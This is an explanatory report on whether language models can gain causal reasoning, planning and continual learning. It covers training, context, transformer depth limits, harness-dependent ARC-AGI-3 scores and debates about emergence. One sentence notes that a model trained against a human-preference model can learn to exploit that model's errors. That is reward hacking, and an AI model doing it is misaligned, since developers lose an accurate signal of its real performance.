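# Whether AI Systems Can Acquire Causal Reasoning, Long-Horizon Planning and Continual Learning

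## How current AI systems learn and what they are said to lack

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT and, increasingly, AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Critics say these systems cannot work out what causes what, carry a plan through a long task, or learn from experience. Some critics expect engineers to solve these problems, while others argue that no system of this design will ever have these abilities, because each one needs a mechanism that the design lacks.

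Judging that argument takes some knowledge of how the systems work, especially what changes inside them and when. It also matters what it would take to add a missing ability. The ability may need only better use of an existing model, or it may need more training, added parts around the model, or a new architecture, meaning a different basic design for the network.

Most of this explanation uses one example. A small travel company in Mumbai maintains its booking website with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software. Customers complain that bookings made shortly after midnight show the previous day's date, and a manager types a request for the agent to fix this.

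### How developers make a model

The model inside the agent is a network of simple units. Each connection between two units has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. The weights start random, and training consists of adjusting them. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer. Its central mechanism, attention, computes which earlier pieces of text are most relevant to each new piece.

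The first stage is pretraining. Software splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and runs the network over them. At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token, so the penalty is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights, with 49 billion active for any one token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

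At this stage the network learns grammar, geography and Python so far as they help with prediction, without anyone programming them in. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the other techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that this one process produces. He wants developers to track progress by perplexity, the exponential of the average penalty. A perplexity of 4 means that the network's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

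A pretrained network produces likely text, so it may continue a bug report with a second complaint rather than a fix. Developers therefore train it further. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate good answers, and then use reinforcement learning, in which its attempts earn rewards and training makes the better-rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. No human has to judge the attempts when a program can check them, either by comparing a mathematical answer with the known one or by running tests on code. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes it as the method of choice for eliciting reasoning from language models.

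Suppose the network makes eight attempts at repairing a bug and three pass the tests. Each passing attempt gets a reward of 1 and each failing one gets 0, so the average is 0.375. A common procedure, group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt against the average of its group. In the simplest version, a passing attempt scores +0.625 and a failing one −0.375. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in passing attempts and lowers the probability of those in failing ones. *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating practice problems for such training, defines the objective as maximising the expected value of r − βD, where r is the reward, D measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from that of a reference model, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised.

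The reward carries little information. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that it comes once, at the end of an attempt, and shows whether the attempt succeeded but not where it went wrong. Many tasks also have no automatic check for success. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook on this kind of training, notes that a program mostly cannot verify open-ended helpfulness, so developers rely instead on a second model trained on human preferences, whose errors the first model can learn to exploit. The method suits bug fixes but is a poor fit for month-long projects, which get only one verdict at the end and involve much that no test measures.

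The contribution of each training stage has varied over time. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads Pachocki's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. He credits OpenAI's progress over that period almost entirely to later training and the shift towards models that reason in writing. On his reading, pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3. This is plausible but uncertain, because OpenAI admits that it measured on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact.

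### Fixed weights

After the developer releases the model, its weights stay fixed. Praising an answer does not change them, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. The travel company's agent still runs on the same network after a thousand repairs. When a chatbot seems to remember a customer, it is retrieving earlier chats from a separate database. Transformer compares this to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

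Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A person or program must supply any information about later events as text. Developers change a model's weights between versions, but they have reasons not to let the weights change during use. New training can erase old abilities, and hostile users could teach a model to misbehave. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has added, according to Transformer, that earlier safety test results might no longer apply to a model that keeps learning.

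Some laboratories have experimented with letting models change their own weights. In a November 2026 preprint, Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of them, as The Rio Times describes in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The best edit raised the model's accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. The newspaper found no independent replication.

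### What changes during use

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at one time. It includes the manager's request, the files that the agent has opened and whatever the model has written so far, so it changes while the model is in use. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models both have windows of a million tokens, roughly a dozen novels. In the standard form of attention, the network compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation. DeepSeek-AI changed the architecture so that, at a million tokens, its new model uses 27% of its predecessor's computation per token and 10% of its memory for stored results about earlier text.

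In-context learning is when material in the window changes what a model does without changing its weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, made it widely known. Its experiments typically put 10 to 100 worked examples of a task into the window, followed by a new case, and larger models made better use of the examples. The coding agent does something similar when it reads three of the company's files and then names its new functions in the company's style.

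*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts that older systems were poor at picking up a task from a few examples, and that some researchers took this as evidence that human learning often relies on building models of the world rather than on recognising patterns. Networks trained on next-token prediction then turned out to be good at picking up tasks this way. Whether this is learning is disputed. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a way of activating knowledge that the network already gained in pretraining.

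A model can also add to its own context by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it produces before its answer and can build on. For the midnight bookings, it might write that the database stores times in universal time and Mumbai is five and a half hours ahead, so a booking at 00:30 is stored as 19:00 on the previous day, and that the page prints the stored date without converting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, compares answers with and without a chain of thought, using a riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it and dry until someone drowns it. A model that answered immediately said a sugar cube. One that wrote out its reasoning considered a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean.

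Reinforcement learning makes models more likely to write chains of thought. Large-scale training on verifiable rewards, for example, led the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to write long chains and check its own work in them. In Mint's account in *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that chains of thought drastically increase capabilities but do not lower perplexity at all. The chains can also stray from the problem or become repetitive.

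The model described so far only produces text. A scaffold (or harness) is the software around it that gives it tools, notes, memory or repeated calls. In the travel company's case, the scaffold puts the request and a list of available tools into the context window. The model writes a command to search the code, and the scaffold runs it and adds the output to the window. The model then writes a correction and a command to run the tests. Two tests fail, the scaffold adds the error messages to the window, and the model revises its correction until the tests pass. If the model also saves a note that the database uses universal time, the scaffold can load that note next week, when the window would otherwise contain nothing from the first repair. An engineer can improve such an agent a good deal by changing the scaffold, without changing the model's weights.

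### Three abilities in dispute

Causal reasoning is the ability to distinguish what causes something from what merely occurs alongside it. Suppose a clinic finds that 80 of 100 patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 50 of 100 who didn't take it. If 80 of the patients who took the drug were young, compared with only 20 of the others, and 90% of young patients and 40% of old ones recover with or without it, then age accounts for the whole difference (72 + 8 recoveries in one group, 18 + 32 in the other) and the drug does nothing. The coding agent faces the same kind of question when a website slows down in a week with both a software update and a holiday rush.

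Planning means choosing actions by evaluating where sequences of them would lead. An example is a month-long project to replace a company's payment system while customers continue to pay through it. The order of steps matters, and a careless choice in the first week may cause problems only in the third. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans, as New Kerala reported in *Today's AI cannot make long-term coherent plans* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise included independent multi-day projects among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. That judgement may already be out of date, because the report drew on evidence from before December 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving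 rapidly* (2026), for the evaluation group METR, that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Continual learning means improving through a sequence of experiences while keeping what one learned before. A new clerk at a travel company might ask how refunds work in her first week, but by her sixth she handles unusual cases alone and knows which hotels lose bookings. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis says that AI has a "goldfish brain" because what it looks up does not change the model and is gone after the session. He told Big Technology that general intelligence may need one or two more big breakthroughs, and named continual learning among them.

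Others in the field disagree about how hard continual learning will be to achieve. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem", and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that it may be less difficult than it seems, and the researcher Nathan Lambert expects larger systems of the present kind to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. These views, all reported by Transformer, are forecasts by informed people, several of whom run companies with a stake in the answer, and they do not settle what the systems can do.

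### The missing-mechanism argument

The claim that a system will never have an ability needs more than a list of present failures. It usually rests on an argument of this form:

1. The capability requires a certain mechanism.
2. Systems of this kind lack that mechanism.
3. Therefore systems of this kind cannot have the capability.

The mechanism said to be missing for causal reasoning is intervention, which means setting a variable from outside, as an experimenter does by randomly choosing which patients get a drug. The first premise of the argument is that a learner needs interventions in its data to distinguish causes from correlations, a claim that draws on the theory of what can be learned from observation alone. The second is that training text contains no interventions by the model, only records of what other people saw and wrote. The conclusion is that a language model can repeat what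 people have said about causes but cannot reason about them.

The version about planning starts from programs such as chess engines, which compare where possible sequences of moves lead before choosing a move. According to this argument, planning requires such search or look-ahead. A language model therefore cannot plan, however sensible its next step may look, because it produces one token after another and has no component that searches.

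The argument that a deployed model cannot learn continually has two premises: learning requires a lasting change to the weights, and a deployed model's weights do not change. Transformer uses the first premise when it defines learning as what happens when a model updates its weights.

All three arguments are valid, so anyone who rejects a conclusion has to reject at least one of its premises, and each premise can be disputed.

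## What it means for a system to lack a capability

Every missing-mechanism argument has a premise that language models lack something. But a system can lack an ability in several ways, and each needs a different fix. Suppose the travel company's coding agent fails to fix the midnight bookings. The scaffold may have cut off the part of the error message that mentioned time zones, in which case the agent is able to do the job and the company only has to show it the whole message. If the booking software is written in a programming language that hardly appeared in the training text, the developer has to train the model on more code in that language.

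The agent might also correct the date on one page and leave the same fault on ten others, because its training rewarded passing tests that each covered only one page. More of the same training would not fix this. The developer would have to reward something else or add a component, such as a program that searches the whole website for similar faults after each repair. In the worst case, the job requires a computation that no setting of the weights can perform, and the developer needs a new architecture.

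| What is wrong | What would supply the ability | Evidence for this diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is present, but the prompt or scaffold does not draw it out | Better prompting or a better scaffold | The same weights succeed under a different prompt or scaffold |
| The model could learn it but has not yet | More training | Further training of the same kind brings success on fresh cases |
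| The training objective does not reward it | A different objective, or added parts | Rewarded scores rise while the ability stays flat, until the objective changes |
| The architecture cannot express it | A new architecture | A mathematical proof, matched by failures under every kind of training |

A success is easier to interpret than a failure. If a model succeeds with a new prompt that does not contain the solution, the ability was already in its weights. If it fails, it might still succeed with a different prompt or after another month of training.

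Critics who blame a missing ability on the training objective usually take too little care. Next-token prediction does not directly reward knowledge of geography, but networks learned geography because it helped them predict text. A critic who says that an objective does not reward planning therefore has to show that planning would not help indirectly, or change the objective and see whether the ability appears. Even if it does, it can be unclear whether the new training created the ability or drew out one that the network had learned in pretraining but did not use.

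Failed training runs, however many, cannot prove that an architecture rules out a capability, because the right weights may exist even if training never found them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes this kind of training difficulty in a task where a model tracks five objects through a series of swaps. Standard training can have difficulty identifying the few tokens in each example that matter much for success, and can get stuck on a poor solution.

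### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists have long faced the same problem with people and animals. They separate competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion, following a distinction the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. A student can do well on an exam by cheating, or know the material but panic and do badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the psychologist Chaz Firestone's 2020 argument that comparisons between humans and machines should respect this distinction.

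Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers apply the distinction between performance and competence to language models in only one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model with a good score lacks competence, but seldom that a model with a bad score has it. To avoid the human overtones of "knowledge", Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions.

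Hu and Frank, for example, tested whether models prefer "every child has studied" to "every child have studied". They asked the models directly which sentence was better, and also compared the probabilities the models gave to each. The models often did better on the probability comparison. Answering a question about grammar is a separate skill from following grammar, so a model that fails at the first may be quite good at the second.

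Unequal test conditions can also make a system seem to lack a capability it has. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples in their prompts, the models did as well as the people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) raises the related worry that researchers may dismiss people's mistakes as irrelevant to competence while expecting near-perfect accuracy from a network.

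If a defender can blame every failure on less than ideal conditions, no failure can count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf answer that a failure is excusable when its cause lies outside the parts and operations that explain the system's successes. This rule is sensible but hard to apply without examining the system's internals.

A dispute about analogies illustrates the difficulty. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat average human performance on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, performance dropped, and they concluded that the models had no general competence at analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do poorly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If they are right, giving the models such a tool would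 close the gap. If Lewis and Mitchell are right, the tool would help with the counting but not with the underlying weakness at analogy, so a fair test would need shuffled puzzles that involve no counting.

### Block's lookup table

Whether good performance can ever prove competence is a separate problem, which the philosopher Ned Block illustrated in 1981 with an imaginary machine built to hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every string of characters that two people could type in that time and keep those in which one party's replies are all sensible. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next reply from it.

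Block imagined a machine that could converse as sensibly as a person for an hour by looking up its replies in a list prepared in advance. He thought the machine clearly had no intelligence of its own, because the people who made the list had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block's machine is a problem for the definition of competence as a capacity to meet a standard, because it meets the standard. Millière and Rathkopf add that competence requires general and flexible computation. They say that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle new ones. But Block's table has an entry for every conversation that fits into the hour, so no judge could find a new case within that time. A judge could tell the machine from a person only if the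 conversation ran past the hour, because the machine would then have nothing left to look up. Whether a method is general must therefore depend partly on what it would do outside the range of the test.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because even a 100-character conversation on a 30-key keyboard has about 10<sup>148</sup> possible versions, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. When a real system succeeds on cases drawn at random from such a huge range, it must be computing something rather than retrieving a stored answer. So in practice, behaviour is much better evidence than Block's argument might suggest.

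Real systems can still memorise part of a task. The coding agent's training data may include hundreds of public programs with the midnight bug and its fix. The company could test the agent on an office in Kathmandu, which is five hours and forty-five minutes ahead of universal time, to see whether it handles that offset correctly.

Researchers can also look inside a network. Nanda and colleagues examined a transformer trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network had formed a general method for adding, but memorised answers interfered with it, so the network scored poorly on new sums until further training removed those answers. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that it had not yet learned to add. Inspection can also mislead, as Millière and Rathkopf note, because researchers can find a circuit that contributes little to what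 the network does.

### A limit that comes from the architecture

One limit on transformers can be proved under certain assumptions. It involves a task with five cups in a row, which hold a red, blue, green, yellow and white ball in that order. Each instruction rearranges the balls (a permutation), and the task is to say where every ball ends up after a long list of instructions. With the list "swap cups 1 and 2, swap 2 and 5, swap 1 and 3", the row becomes blue, red, green, yellow, white, then blue, white, green, yellow, red, and finally green, white, blue, yellow, red. A patient child can follow a list of any length by moving the balls one instruction at a time.

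A transformer that has to answer immediately can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence. It consists of a stack of layers, and one run through the stack, called a forward pass, produces one token. Each layer works on the whole text in parallel but can use only what the layers below have computed. A longer list of instructions adds parallel computation within each layer, but in a network with 50 layers, information still passes through at most 50 successive steps, whether the list has ten instructions or ten thousand.

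Some long lists of instructions don't need the depth. A network can work out whether a light is on after a thousand flips of its switch by counting the flips in parallel and checking whether the total is even. A parallel shortcut also exists for rearranging four balls, but with five, the mathematical structure that allows the shortcut disappears. The obvious parallel method is to merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, so that each pair becomes a single rearrangement, then merge the results the same way, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,000 instructions and 20 for a million, so the number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays the same.

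The proof that no cleverer method exists depends on the conjecture that two classes of problem, TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup>, are different. TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose size grows no faster than some power of the input length, and which may include gates that take a majority vote. In NC<sup>1</sup>, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, as it does in the merging method. A single forward pass stays within TC<sup>0</sup>, but Barrington showed in 1986 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC<sup>1</sup>. Hence, as *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) explains, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve the problem in one pass unless the two classes are the same. Most specialists believe that they differ, but nobody has proved it.

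The result also assumes that the network's depth stays fixed as the list grows, and that the numbers inside the network have at most about as many digits as it takes to write down the list's length. It concerns lists that can grow without limit, so a given transformer may still handle short ones correctly.

Chain of thought gets round the limit. If the model writes down the position of the balls after each instruction, each token becomes input for the next pass. A list of 1,000 instructions then gets at least 1,000 passes, each with only one easy step to perform. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the gain is slight if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states,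 such as the five cups with their 120 arrangements. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps limited in the same way.

These positive results assume a slightly idealised transformer. Its attention divides equally among the tokens it selects and ignores the rest, each position attends only to earlier ones, and the network normalises its internal values in a slightly more general way than usual. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for networks whose internal values have a fixed number of digits. It also reports that chains of thought greatly improved accuracy at composing permutations, especially in networks with few layers.

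These results show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ceiling of a Task*, using small transformers, mostly with four layers, and lists of 8 to 128 permutations. In one version of the task, each list combined into one of 60 possible rearrangements, so a guess would be right about 1.7% of the time. Models that learned to write out the running result solved lists of every length. When the researchers erased this chain of results before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, including in models trained further with reinforcement learning. Models without a chain solved short lists but failed on long ones, and the more layers they had, the longer the lists they could solve. This pattern is expected from a limit on depth, and a shortage of training alone would not explain it.

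He and colleagues also erased the written reasoning of larger, publicly available models working on competition mathematics, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many successive steps those problems need. Even if a single pass could solve a problem, a model that has learned to reason in writing might do badly when that writing is erased.

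Whether transformers can track the cups depends on what we count as the system. If the conjecture holds, a single forward pass cannot do it for long lists, however the network is trained or prompted. The same network can do it if it is allowed to write before answering. Another option is to change the architecture. Geiping and colleagues built a network that can run the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, and its scores on reasoning tests rose with the number of repetitions.

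In practice, a chain of thought has to fit into the context window unless a scaffold carries the results forward. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that the longest chains in their theory would probably take too much computation to run on a large model.

### Which system is being judged

The same question arises for scaffolds, and two scores from September 2026 show how much the answer can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based puzzle games, the successor to two sets of static puzzles. A player gets no instructions and must discover the rules and goal by acting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, reports that humans can solve every game. The score depends on how few actions a player takes as well as on whether it succeeds. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that a model that takes 100 actions where the human standard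 is 10 earns only 1% for that level, because the formula squares the ratio of 10 to 100.

On 3 September, ARC Prize published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on its ARC-AGI-3 test. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the first score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The second came from a Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. The two scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the full results allow a cleaner comparison.

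| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Even with reasoning effort set to none, the model did far better in the second harness than at full effort in the first. The second harness also cost less to run, at $18,817 for the 99.9% result compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% result in the first.

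ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the one to compare across models because it tests every model through the same minimal interface. The interface provides all the information needed to solve each game but leaves the choice of what to remember to the model. ARC Prize believes that a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under these conditions. It now publishes both figures and states in its testing policy that they measure different things.

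It makes sense to be strict about scaffolds because people can build their own solutions into them. The Decoder reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 97.1% on one familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The knowledge was evidently in the harness. OpenAI's features, by contrast, hold no knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are open to all users and were not developed for the test, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

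OpenAI had already tested an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without such features in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the earliest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old moves raised the score to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its explanation is plausible and consistent with ARC Prize's later results with Astra.

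Most of the points Astra missed under the Standard harness therefore seem to reflect an ability that it had but that the harness didn't draw out. People playing the games remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the Provider Adapter may even be the fairer condition for comparing Astra with people. Comparisons between models need to use the same harness, which many reports ignored. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% under that harness, still eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol.

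## What it means for a capability to emerge

Researchers often call an ability emergent when a newer or larger model can do something that earlier ones could hardly do. Emergence matters to missing-mechanism arguments because, if capabilities can appear that nobody built in, a critic cannot rule one out by listing a system's parts. But researchers use the term for anything from a surprising test score to a reorganisation inside the network, and these are not equally good evidence.

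### From physics to language models

Discussions of emergence usually start with *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Anderson (1972). He accepted that all matter obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could work out from those laws how large systems behave. His simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the tip. The nitrogen slips through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second, so over time the molecule favours neither orientation, as the symmetry of the laws requires. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, flips at a tenth of the rate, and sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip.

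Sugar obeys the same laws as ammonia, yet it keeps a handedness that someone who knew only small molecules would not expect. In very large systems, such changes become sharp phase transitions. They can also be hard to foresee. Anderson notes that physicists knew every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. If neural networks are similar, they can develop new behaviour without a new kind of part. But this is only an analogy, and it gives no reason to expect any particular ability as networks grow.

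*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to language models with a simpler definition. An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The evidence comes from models that are now outdated. On a test of short arithmetic problems, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply only at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion for the same jump. The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

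In the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when it was given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be the cause, and proposed training a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without that change.

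This definition concerns only behaviour. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word for cases in which the network has also formed a new internal organisation, one that permits a simpler description of how it works. Their model is a fluid, which engineers can describe by its pressure and total mass without tracking every molecule. They list five conditions and expect at least some of them to hold:

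- Adding more parts produces a new organisation.
- The system changes abruptly, as in a phase transition.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It discovers new basic elements with which to encode what it meets.
- What it learned on one task works on different ones.

On this view, a sudden jump in scores is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A program that lacks its last control loop does nothing useful, and adding the loop makes it work at once, but nobody would call that emergence. The best candidate that Krakauer and colleagues discuss is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to form an internal picture of the board. They are cautious even about this case, because a later study described it as a large collection of rules of thumb, and they see only weak evidence that the network relied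 on the picture.

They also separate capability from intelligence, which they describe as doing more with less. A pocket calculator is capable but not intelligent, because it cannot adapt its methods to new problems. Some language models may resemble an enormous collection of calculators, but that would not settle whether AI systems can acquire the capabilities discussed in this report. A coding agent that successfully plans a month-long project can plan, even if it does so inefficiently. The stricter definition is more useful as a safeguard against mistaking memorised answers for a new capability. Memorisation can produce a jump in scores, but it is a much less likely explanation if researchers find a general method inside the network.

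### How steady progress can look sudden

Some jumps may come from how researchers mark the answers, as *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued. Suppose the travel company's agent has to write a 20-token command, and a single wrong token makes it fail. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole command is right with probability p<sup>20</sup>.

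| Accuracy per token | Commands entirely right | Average wrong tokens per command |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

Someone who counts only perfect commands sees a model go from almost useless to fairly reliable. Someone who counts wrong tokens sees steady progress.

To link this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the average penalty per token falls smoothly as a network grows, following (N/c)<sup>α</sup>, where N is the number of weights, c is a positive constant and α is a negative constant. The probability of a correct token is then exp(−(N/c)<sup>α</sup>), and the probability of n correct tokens in a row is roughly exp(−n(N/c)<sup>α</sup>). When n is large, the second probability stays near zero for small networks and then climbs steeply as they grow. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens in real answers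 are not independent, but the curves look much like the published ones.

Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.70 gets about one command in 1,250 entirely right, so it would very likely score zero on a test of 100 commands. Multiple-choice tests have a similar flaw, because a model gets full credit once it rates the correct option most probable. With two options, its answer changes from wrong to right when the probability it gives the correct option rises from 49% to 51%.

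Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by testing the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make them correct, the jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when it was scored on the probability it gave to the correct option.

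The objection explains many of the published curves. The jumps still matter, because the company needs commands that run, and a command with one wrong token is as useless to it as one with four. The objection also weakens an argument that critics often use, because if a score of zero can hide steady improvement, a model that fails every question on a test may be quite close to passing.

Wei and colleagues had noticed part of this a year earlier. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models gave steadily higher probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they argued that strict scoring of final answers does not explain why the intermediate steps of a solution also go from random to better than random.

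### Jumps that remain under a smoother measure

Pretraining loss may be a better guide than model size to when a capability emerges. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by this loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token on average. Models with the same loss did equally well on a range of tasks, even when they differed in size and amount of training text. On some tasks, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a threshold, even when performance was scored with continuous measures. The finding holds for models that share an architecture, a body of training text and a way of splitting text into tokens, so it doesn't give a universal threshold. It does suggest that a small model may fail because it has had too little training rather than because it has too few weights.

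Other evidence comes from inside networks. In what researchers call grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to get new ones right. Nanda and colleagues examined the best-understood case, a transformer that learned to add as on a clock face. The network developed a general method for adding, a real change in how it worked, before its scores on new examples jumped.

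*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends this to small language models. The study used the Pythia family at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. Certain abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned the attention patterns they depend on. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports discontinuous changes, found using internal measures because Schaeffer's group had shown that test scores can mislead. These results come closer to what Krakauer and colleagues ask for, although nobody has shown that the abilities of the largest models appear in the same way.

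Random starting weights can also produce jumps. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small models to add numbers and then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. At many model sizes, some models handled the longer numbers well and others handled them badly, with few in between.

Suppose a successful training run scores 95% and an unsuccessful one 5%, and the share of successful runs rises from 10% in small models to 50% in medium ones and 90% in large ones. The average score then rises evenly, from 14% to 50% to 86%. But a laboratory that trains one model of each size might see 5%, 5% and 95%, and conclude that the ability appears only in large models. Zhao and colleagues found some starting points that gave a smooth curve and others that gave a sudden jump. Developers rarely train their largest models more than once, so one large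 model's failure at a task is weak evidence that models of its size cannot do it.

### Whether anyone can forecast it

If the marking causes a jump, finer measurement should make it predictable. Suppose each tenfold increase in training halves the agent's errors per token, so its per-token accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.95. Another tenfold increase would bring accuracy to 0.975 and raise the share of perfect commands from 36% to about 60%. An engineer who had recorded only perfect commands would have seen 1%, 12% and 36%, and would find the next number much harder to predict. The method works only if the trend continues and the engineer knows which smaller quantity to measure. Nobody knows what to measure for a month-long software project, so forecasts for long tasks usually extrapolate the length of the tasks that agents complete.

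A threshold in pretraining loss is less helpful because developers can predict a planned model's loss fairly well, but they learn where the threshold is only after some model has crossed it.

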